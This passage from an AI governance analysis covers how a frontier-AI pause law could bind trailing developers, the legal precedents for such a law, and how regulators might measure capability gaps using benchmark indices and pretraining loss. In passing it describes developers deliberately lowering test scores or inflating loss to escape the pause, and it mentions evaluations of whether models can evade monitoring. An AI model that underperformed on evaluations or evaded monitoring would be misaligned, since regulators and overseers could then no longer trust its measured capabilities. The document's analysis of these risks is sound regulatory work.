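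The Commerce proposal also included two measures that would have made plans harder to hide. First, it covered anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. Such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, so owning one is good evidence that a company could do a large run, whatever its written plans. Second, a company that had reported a covered activity would have had to file a statement in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing to report. To conceal a run during that time, the company would have had to lie to the government, which is a more serious step than staying silent.

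The proposal's timetable would be too slow for a pause, however, because notices would be due only every three months. If B decided on a new run on 16 January, it would not have to report the run until 15 April, about two weeks before crossing the threshold, and would then have 30 days to answer the government's questions. The AI Act's two-week limit would work much better. The Commerce Department never finalised the proposal, which drew partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

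None of these rules stops a planned training run. A provider that notifies the European Commission can start training the next day. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the provider's duties as notifying the Commission and taking steps to ensure the model's safety and security. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented its 2024 proposal as a reporting requirement.

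California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. It would have required developers to put certain safety measures in place before training. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The developer would have made its own reasonable assessment of that cost, using cloud prices at the start of training. Even SB 1047 would have set conditions for training rather than holding back one company because of another's model.

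These texts show that legislators can write rules about training that has not happened yet, but they are much weaker evidence that such rules would work for a halt. A company that falls under the 2024 proposal by mistake has to fill in forms, so it has little reason to dispute what "plans" means, while a company that stood to lose six months of training would have a strong reason to.

### Predictions in competition law

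Competition authorities have more experience restricting companies based on predictions. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 3, a gatekeeper must normally already have an entrenched and durable position, but a platform that meets the other conditions also qualifies if "it is foreseeable that it will enjoy such a position in the near future".

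The Act imposes fewer duties on such a company than on an established gatekeeper. Under Article 17, the Commission may choose only from a list of nine duties, such as letting users take their data elsewhere. It must choose those that are "appropriate and necessary" to prevent the company from entrenching itself by unfair means, and it must review the designation.

A pause law could follow the same principle by restricting followers less than the leader. If the regulator has tested A's model but only expects B to build something similar, it has a weaker case for interfering with B's existing models or smaller experiments. But a platform may still become entrenched as long as it does so fairly, whereas a pause law would bind B to keep it from passing the threshold at all. The law must therefore make B stop the training run that would take it past that point, however light its other duties are,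 and B would probably mind that restriction most.

The Commission has relied on a forecast in at least one decision under the Act. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) describes the April 2024 decision on iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets. The number of users was below the Act's threshold, but the Commission found that it was close and would soon rise. The Commission also considered user lock-in, network effects and Apple's advantages of scale, and concluded that Apple's position was already entrenched. The forecast therefore supported a finding about the present. A regulator with doubts about C could likewise build its case by combining a forecast with facts such as the chips C has bought and the run it has in progress.

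These investigations would be too slow for a pause law. Under Article 17, the Commission aims to decide within 12 months whether to designate a gatekeeper, or within five months if the company meets the size thresholds but has seriously challenged the presumption. B would cross the threshold in four months. A pause law needs decisions within weeks, so it has to settle as many questions as it can in advance.

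American merger law shows how much proof a court may require. In *FTC v. Meta*, the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. It argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own fitness app, so the purchase would remove a future competitor. Judge Edward Davila required a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered the market, which he took to mean a likelihood noticeably greater than 50%. Meta had plenty of money and virtual-reality engineers, but it lacked the ability to produce fitness content and the studios to film it. Its employees had discussed moving into fitness, but Davila did not think the evidence showed that Meta would probably have done so on its own.

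Davila denied the FTC's request on 31 January 2023. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *So Much Potential Competition, So Little Available Feasible Means* that the FTC did not appeal but still claimed some vindication, because the judge had accepted that losing a potential competitor can be a reason to block a merger. The court was willing to consider a prediction but found the FTC's evidence too weak.

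For a pause, the case suggests that a regulator should have to prove both that a follower has the means to cross the threshold and that it intends to try. Intent should be easier to prove than it was for the FTC, because B's business is already training frontier models and it has probably reserved the computing power for its next one. It is uncertain whether that training run will succeed, and *FTC v. Meta* is little help there because the court never reached the question of how good Meta's fitness app would have been.

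The standard may also be too high for a pause. If a regulator has a 45% chance of being right about a merger, a court can reasonably allow the merger, because the likely harm from a mistake is a less competitive market. A 45% chance that B will build a dangerous model within six months is much more alarming. A legislature that copied the phrase "reasonable probability" into a pause law could end up setting a standard above 50% without intending to.

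### What the law has to specify

The *window* needs a start, an end and an event that must fall between them. That event is the use of computing power in the plan test above, and the crossing of the threshold in the forecast test. The choice of event determines what happens to C, which would train during the spring but not cross until September. Crossing is the better event because the pause exists to prevent it. The law can still use a planned run to decide which companies must explain themselves.

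The window has to grow with the pause, so the law should not fix its end at six months. It could instead cover every developer that will probably cross before the pause on A is due to end. This formula should be in place before any trigger. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which analyzes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, points out that an American agency has to give notice, take comments and explain its reasons when it rewrites binding requirements. With the formula already in the rules, the regulator could cover C by extending the pause, without making a new rule.

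The *standard of proof* is the strength of evidence that a decision needs. American courts commonly use "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, and "clear and convincing evidence", which is stricter. A pause law should set this standard separately from the probability cutoff, which is the minimum chance of crossing that justifies binding a company. For example, a regulator might have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that B has a certain number of chips and a certain benchmark score, and then show that these facts imply a chance above the cutoff. If the law says only that B will "probably" cross, courts would have to work out whether "probably" refers to the standard of proof or the cutoff.

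The effect of the *burden of proof* depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the evidence gives B a 40% chance of crossing within the window. If the standard is more likely than not, B can continue under either test. The regulator carries the burden under a forecast test and fails, because 40% is less than half. B carries it under a mixed test and succeeds, because it has a 60% chance of not crossing. The burden then matters only when the evidence is too thin to support an estimate. If the standard is a 75% likelihood, neither side can meet it, so B can continue under the forecast test but has to stop under the mixed test. With that standard, shifting the burden changes the outcome for every company whose chance of crossing is between 25% and 75%, and many real followers may be in that range.

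There is a good case for putting the burden on B, since B knows most about its own plans. But B can't show that its model will fall short of a capability it can't measure. Khan observes that researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and that OpenAI's framework doesn't define "severe risk" even though several of its provisions rely on the term. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its AI-research threshold. The regulator would therefore have to give B a set of tests to use as a proxy for the threshold, without revealing the secrets of A's model. If the regulator can't do that, it should carry the burden itself.

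The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator does not finish in time. Under OpenAI's framework, as Khan describes it, a government body must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and a developer may release its model if the evaluation misses the deadline. That default is risky in a pause because an understaffed regulator could free B by failing to read its rebuttal. If B instead had to wait until the regulator finished, the regulator would have little reason to hurry, so the law would need to set a short deadline that B could enforce in court, alongside the usual right to a hearing and a fixed expiry date.

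The law must also name the right entities in a corporate group. If an order named only Google DeepMind, for example, another company owned by Alphabet could carry out the same training run. SB 53 defines an affiliate as any person that controls a company, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. But it counts affiliates only when adding up revenue to decide whether a developer is large, and its duties apply only to the developer. A pause should bind affiliates too, at least for runs above the limit, without restricting the group's other business.

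The 2024 Commerce proposal covered organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. A branch is part of the same legal company, so the proposal apparently would not have covered a separate subsidiary formed under foreign law, such as Irish law, unless the rule applied to it in some other way. For a company that might move a training run abroad, a test based on control is better than one based on place of registration. A control test is not enough for partnerships, because B could ask an independent cloud company to train the model for it. The Commission's guidelines count development performed "on behalf of" a provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and a pause law could use similar words.

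With these choices made, the mixed test might read:

> If a developer or any of its affiliates intends to use more than 10²⁵ operations in a training run before the pause on the leader is due to end, neither they nor anyone acting for them shall begin or continue that run unless the developer shows that the chance of their training a model with the capability named in the trigger before that date is below the cutoff.

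## Measuring how far behind each developer is

In the example, B is four months behind A, C is eight and D is twelve, but a real regulator would have to measure those gaps. It could start with public test results, but no single test is enough, because companies report scores on different *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks) and the best models soon get nearly everything right on an old one. A *capability index* avoids both problems by combining many benchmarks into one score, so that a regulator can compare models from different developers and dates.

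### How a capability index works

The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a single number can describe a model's capability. Each benchmark has two numbers of its own, a difficulty and a slope. The score they expect a model to get is:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

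The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and it is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty.

On the paper's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and its successor GPT-5 has 2.65. On three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3, the formula gives these scores:

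| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 57% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Only the middle benchmark separates the two models clearly. The first is too easy for both and the last is too hard.

Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The models didn't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Models from the years between can link an old model and a new one that have no benchmark in common, because some were tested on the old benchmarks and some on the new ones.

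The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a score of 160 means nothing by itself. Epoch's public version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Differences in score can be interpreted using a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). They estimate that the time horizon of the best models doubles every four to five months. If B is four months behind A, B's model can therefore handle tasks roughly half as long as A's can.

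The weakest assumption is that one number is enough to describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues adopted it for simplicity and say it is plainly false. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Coding ability matters much more than reading images for a threshold about automating AI research, so a general index could understate how far ahead a developer like Anthropic is.

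### From points to months

Epoch AI estimates that the best available models gained about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At the later rate, which is 1.25 points a month, a difference of 5 points is 4 months. If A's model scored 175, B's would score 170, C's 165 and D's 160.

The exact rate makes little difference while the trend is steady, but a change of pace matters much more. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 14 points a year, counted from the first reasoning models in September 2024, and a more recent estimate of its frontier trend is 16.6. At those rates, a 5-point gap is 4.3 or 3.6 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the earlier trend. If the frontier kept gaining 11.5 points every five months, a 5-point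 gap would be only about two months. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a new trend, but if the trend were real, a regulator that kept dividing by 15 would overstate every gap in months.

These rates are for the leaders, but B's gap depends on B's own speed. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the best score of Elon Musk's xAI rose from 146.9 to 153.9, a gain of 7 points. The Chinese developer Moonshot went from 140.6 to 157.3, a gain of almost 17. At those rates, if both were 5 points behind the leader, Moonshot would need under four months to catch up and xAI nearly nine.

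A regulator can also measure the gap by finding the date when the frontier first reached the follower's present level. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in mid-July 2026. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, a little over four months earlier. Dividing the gap in points by the trend gives almost the same answer. The dating method needs only a ranking of the models, so it would still work if a point at 170 represented more progress than a point at 130. But it measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level, and the follower may take more or less time to make the same progress.

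### Gaps between developers in 2026

Epoch AI's scores for models released up to 2 August 2026 give the broadest comparison. The months in this table are based on an assumed rate of 15 points a year.

| Developer | Best model, with release date | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
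| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731, 31 July | 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 8 July | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | 8.6 | 6.9 |
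| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5, 28 April | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | 20.0 | 16.0 |

The intervals are wide compared with the gaps. Moonshot is the closest match to B, at just over four months behind. But if the errors in its score and Anthropic's are independent, the 90% range for the difference between the two scores is about 1 to 9 points, or one to seven months. We can't tell from the table whether Moonshot falls inside a six-month window, and it is even harder to tell for the four developers between six and seven months behind.

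Another problem is that a developer's measured lag grows by a month every month between releases, then drops suddenly when a new model comes out. Under the same conversion, applied to releases between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the trend to 5.7 months behind it. Anthropic ranged from 1.2 to 7.1 months behind, xAI from 1.0 to 11.5 and DeepSeek from 1.8 to 11.9. Meta had the widest range, from 5.0 to 19.5.

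Meta's lag was greatest in February 2026, when its best model was still Llama 4 Maverick, which had scored 133.0 the previous April. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6, and its lag fell to about five months. A regulator relying on public scores would have classed Meta as safely behind D in February, then discovered in April that it was close to B.

Google DeepMind provides a direct test of the August table. Suppose Fable 5 had triggered a pause on 2 August and the regulator had chosen a six-month window. Google, at 6.3 months behind, would have fallen just outside it. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, well above Fable 5. Google closed an apparent six-month gap in less than three months, so the window would have missed a close follower. Most of the apparent gap arose because Google's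 best public model in August dated from February.

The opposite error is also possible. In April 2026 xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta, which scored 149.2, about 3 points below a Grok model from two months earlier. If a regulator had extended the pause to xAI because it expected steady improvement, it would have restricted a company whose next model scored lower.

The most recent figures still put OpenAI closest to Anthropic. According to Mantell and Stewart, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score in October. Anthropic then moved ahead with Fable 5.2. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, which would put OpenAI 2.4 months behind. On Epoch's version, Gemini 4 Argon is 8 points behind Fable 5.2, or a little over six months, but that compares an October score with a November one. After August, it would be unwise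 to treat the result as Google's real gap.

### Gaps in a single domain

Thresholds apply to particular dangers, and a developer can be closer to the leader in one domain than in another. Epoch AI keeps a separate index for cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The finding dates from 16 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

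Z.ai would have seemed less of a concern on general scores. Its best model in the August data, GLM-5.2, scored 152.0, which put Z.ai behind Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and more than eight months behind Anthropic. GLM-5.3 is newer, so part of the difference may be ordinary progress. But with an eight-month window, the choice of index could decide whether a developer like Z.ai came under the pause, so a regulator whose threshold concerned cyberattacks would still want the cyber figure.

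A model six or seven months behind the leader can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by itself, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security patches that had not yet reached users. If a cyber threshold is well below what the leader can do, a follower may already have crossed it while still far behind on the index. The regulator therefore has to locate both the threshold and the leader on the index.

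Capability is harder to measure in AI research than in hacking. A test can check whether an attack works, but automating research involves many kinds of work, some of which take months to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest review of public models, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

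### Why public scores mislead

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can use. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures for three models it had never released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the index as 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The September model was already stronger than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released.

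The measured gap depends heavily on whether Anthropic's internal models are counted. GPT-6.2 Astra is 3 points behind Fable 5.2 but almost 10 behind Anthropic's best internal model, so OpenAI's gap could be 2.4 months or nearly 8 months. Neither figure is fair, because OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model in November and Anthropic did not have an index score for it. If the regulator compares A's internal model with B's public one, B will look further behind than it is and may fall outside the window. A valid comparison needs each company's best internal model on the same date.

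Benchmarks also become too easy for the best models, and the index can't fully correct for this. Near 50%, a one-point error in a benchmark score has little effect on the estimate of capability. At 97%, the same error shifts the estimate more than eight times as far, because the S-curve is almost flat there. A few errors in the answer key could then look like months of progress. At the other end of the curve, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, since few models had done well on them. In February METR (2026) reported that the best models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set of tasks for measuring time horizons, and that it would have to design longer ones.

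Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests without making it better at anything else. Ho and colleagues list this as a limit of their method in their summary for Epoch's website, along with the effect of how a model is set up for a test. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which probably makes Claude look better by comparison. Under a pause that binds followers, B would have an incentive to score low and might prefer a weak setup.

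Two versions of the same index can give different gaps between the same two models. On Epoch's scores, Fable 5.2 is 8 points better than Fable 5.1, which at 15 points a year is 6.4 months of progress. On Anthropic's scores, the difference is 4.8 points, or 3.8 months. The regulator should commit to one set of benchmarks and one test setup before any trigger, because otherwise A and B will each argue for the version that suits them.

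An index may also be slow to show that a follower is speeding up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months. That is fast enough for studying trends, but by then B would have used up more than half of its four months.

### Records that only companies hold

To avoid these problems, a regulator needs information from inside each company. The most useful information is a complete list of the company's internal models, including those it never plans to sell, with their test results. Anthropic's disclosure shows that at least one developer already tracks its unreleased models on a single scale. The regulator would then have to rerun a sample of the tests itself, using the same tools and computing budget for each company, because a score from B's own staff would depend on how hard they tried.

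Training plans show what models a developer expects to train next. They include each run's expected start and finish dates, its size, and the results of small trial runs used to predict how the large one will turn out. If B's present model is 5 points behind but a much better one is due to finish training in February, the plan is more informative than the score. Such a plan could have corrected the measurement of Google's lag in August. Plans change, so the regulator would need each revision and the reason for it.

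Contracts for chips and data centres show whether a company could speed up. Outsiders can already estimate how much companies spend on computing. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The contracts would also show delivery dates and how much capacity each company has reserved. They are harder to falsify than a forecast because the supplier has a copy.

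But computing power is a poor measure of how good a company's models already are. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. These include some of the best models in the world, and outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures. A regulator that ranked developers by the size of their training runs could have placed Anthropic behind companies with worse models. The disclosure also means that most of the year's Claude models fall below the limit in SB 53.

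*Compute allocation* is the division of a company's chips between research, training and serving customers. It can change within days, well before new chips arrive. If B doubled its research computing by moving chips from serving customers, Parrack's rough square-root relation suggests it would work about 40% faster, and its four-month gap would shrink to under three months.

Deciding what counts as research is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard way to classify how a company uses computing power. They want categories that still work when companies relabel their projects, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They designed the categories for limiting computing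 power, but a regulator could also use them in a monthly report from each follower. Their preference for overcounting is less suitable for measuring a gap, because it would make a company with a large safety programme look faster than it is.

The regulator would also want to know how much of each developer's research AI is doing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that this deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. One indirect sign is how much researchers use coding agents. According to Epoch AI, this use at OpenAI, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Greater use of agents does not necessarily mean faster progress, but a sharp rise at B would be a reason to check whether B is still progressing at its old speed.

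### Pretraining loss

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Reinforcement learning* then rewards it for doing tasks well, such as writing working code. *Pretraining loss* measures how well the model predicts new text after the first stage, and lower is better. Researchers often express it as *perplexity*, and the loss is the logarithm of that number. With natural logarithms and one word-fragment scored at a time, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next fragment an average probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. (The average here is a geometric mean.)

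In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gives the company's own loss figures and argues that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledges that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

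Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss across the 13 models on the curve fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February, about seven times faster. OpenAI measured all 13 on a fixed set of text from its own code, which it had kept out of training.

The main advantage of loss for a regulator is that it is available early. B would know its next model's loss before reinforcement learning began, and so before anyone could benchmark the finished model. Loss also still distinguishes between models after benchmarks have become too easy for them. If B's loss dropped sharply in January, the regulator would have a warning that no public index could provide.

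Converting a difference in loss into months of progress is much less reliable. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. That difference is a little over two months of progress at the pace since February, but about 16 months at the earlier pace. According to 机器之心, METR found that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as improvement in its loss, so the regulator can't assume that a given fall in loss always brings the same gain in capability.

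A regulator also cannot measure the gap between two companies by subtracting one's loss from the other's. Each company used its own text and its own units, so losses of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra do not show that Fable is three times better at prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into fragments differently, which changes the score, and that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. Outsiders have also suggested that the change of pace may be partly an artifact of the measurement.

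A common test could remove most of this problem. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 open-weight models on the same recent texts and corrected for differences in how each model splits text into tokens. Loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text gave closely matching results. He could do this because anyone can download those models. For closed models, an evaluator would have to run hidden text through each company's pretrained model, so the regulator would need access to the model, not just a reported number.

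#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. His most important objection for measuring gaps is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal and 机器之心 give his examples:

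| Model | Loss, on the developer's own text | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but they are 22 points apart on the index, which is nearly 18 months at 15 points a year. A regulator that relied on loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 because its loss is clearly lower, yet GPT-4.5 is 12 points behind o3 on the index.

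In Faisal's account, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. This makes it more useful for showing that a follower should be covered by the pause than for showing that it should be exempt. If B's pretrained model has a very low loss, the finished model will probably be strong, but B may still catch up through reinforcement learning even if the loss is unremarkable.

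Ivanov's results suggest how large that hidden part can be. Among the open-weight models he studied with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 index points higher, about half the yearly gain of the best open-weight models overall. Two models with equal loss and release dates a year apart would therefore differ by about five and a half months of frontier progress. He isn't sure the result applies to closed models. Loss and release date together predicted the index score well, with an R² of 0.90, so loss is still useful once the regulator takes later training into account.

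Kaplan also warns that a company could easily make its loss look worse. As 机器之心 explains, it might change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and the finished product would be just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, but a company that wanted to look weak on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. B would have a strong motive to use such tricks if a high loss kept it out of the pause. A regulator could discourage them by collecting loss from routine training logs, including logs from before the trigger, and by asking B to explain any sudden break in the pattern.

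His remaining objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, but that concerns limits on training, not how to measure gaps. Kaplan would combine an index score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index score of internal models should carry the most weight in measuring a follower's gap. Loss is best used as an early warning, by comparing a model's loss with that of the same company's earlier models.

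### What evaluators can see

Someone has to check all these records, and a company will not readily share its training plans with a rival or publish them. Amodei and Kaplan both support *embedded evaluators*, who would work inside each company and could test models that nobody outside has seen. According to 机器之心, both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea.

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic shows what such access can achieve, because no outsider could have calculated the company's speed-up from public scores. But Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence from the published version. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the full report contained loss figures like those OpenAI later published, though he stresses that he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic withheld those figures at first, then published its own curve within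 weeks of OpenAI's, which suggests that companies will reveal more after a rival does.

The redactions matter less to a regulator than to the public, if the regulator gets the full version. They are still a problem for B, which has a fair claim to see the evidence that it is only four months behind. Courts often deal with trade secrets by letting a party's outside lawyers and experts examine material that the party itself may not see. A pause law could likewise let B's outside expert check how the evaluators compared the two companies, while B's own researchers learn only the result, such as "three to six months behind A".

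An evaluator working only inside A can't produce that result. METR's estimate compared Anthropic with its own past, but measuring the gap between two companies requires running the same tests on both at about the same time. One team should therefore examine A and every plausible follower, using the same hidden tasks and hidden text. The work should begin before any trigger, since eleven weeks is most of the time B needs to catch up. If the team already has a baseline for each company, it can update the figures in days.

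So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have published loss curves and promised access to evaluators. Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other frontier developers to publish their loss figures. Until they do, the regulator will know least about companies like Google and Meta, whose public scores have proved misleading in 2026. The regulator should use wider ranges when estimating how far behind these companies are, which will affect the probability that each crosses the threshold within the window.

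## Forecasting arrival dates and choosing whom to bind

A measured gap describes where a follower is today. To decide whether to bind B, the regulator has to estimate how likely B is to cross the threshold before the pause ends. It can do this in five steps:

1. Take the follower's distance from the threshold, which is its gap minus however far A's model went past the threshold.
2. Divide that distance by the follower's own speed, not the frontier's.
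3. Adjust for unusual changes in the follower's computing power and in what it can learn from other developers.
4. Turn the single date into a range of dates with probabilities.
5. Test the method on capability levels that developers have already passed.

The examples below assume that A has only just crossed the threshold, so B's arrival date matches its four-month gap.

In the third step, a regulator can easily count chip purchases twice, because a follower's recent speed already includes the effect of buying chips at its usual rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year, so a regulator that measured OpenAI's speed over the past year and then added a bonus for new chips would count that growth twice. Only a departure from the usual rate should change the forecast arrival date. For example, if a new data centre doubled B's research computing on 1 February,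 on top of its normal growth, Parrack's square-root relation would move B's arrival from early May to early April.

Some of the inputs are becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. B might move chips into research once A had stopped, so a regulator would need new figures after the trigger.

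### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. Such a developer can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distil the leaders' models, but only invention lets it overtake them. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that all three together probably don't make up for the tenfold gap in computing power.

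That is less reassuring for a pause than it sounds, because a follower only has to reach a fixed level that A has already reached, not overtake A. Copying and distillation are most useful for this kind of catching up. The nearest followers, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, aren't short of computing power either.

Invention is the hardest of the three to forecast, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect more of it from companies with fewer chips. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google produced many of the field's most important advances, including the first reasoning models. For a company like D, the regulator can leave a surprise invention out of the expected date and widen the range to allow for one.

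Copying a new AI method takes months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. So if A's method leaked on 1 January, nobody could have a finished model before April. B, due in early May, would gain a few weeks at most, while C, due in September, could gain several months. Leaks therefore matter more for C's forecast than for B's.

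Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Epoch AI thinks another Chinese developer, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a distilled model's size still limits its performance. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

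A distilled model may also do well on popular benchmarks and worse on everything else, so a follower that depends on distillation could be further from automating AI research than its index score suggests. The follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning. A can also prevent others from distilling its best models by keeping them private. If C gets a third of its speed from distilling A's models and A withdraws them, C would need twelve months instead of eight.

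### Turning one date into a range

Suppose the regulator has followed these steps and reached the invented figures below, in months after the trigger. The table uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each date, so the true date has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard deviation of the mean.

| Follower | Mean arrival | Standard deviation | Chance of arriving within 6 months | Within 10 months |
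|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| D | 12 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

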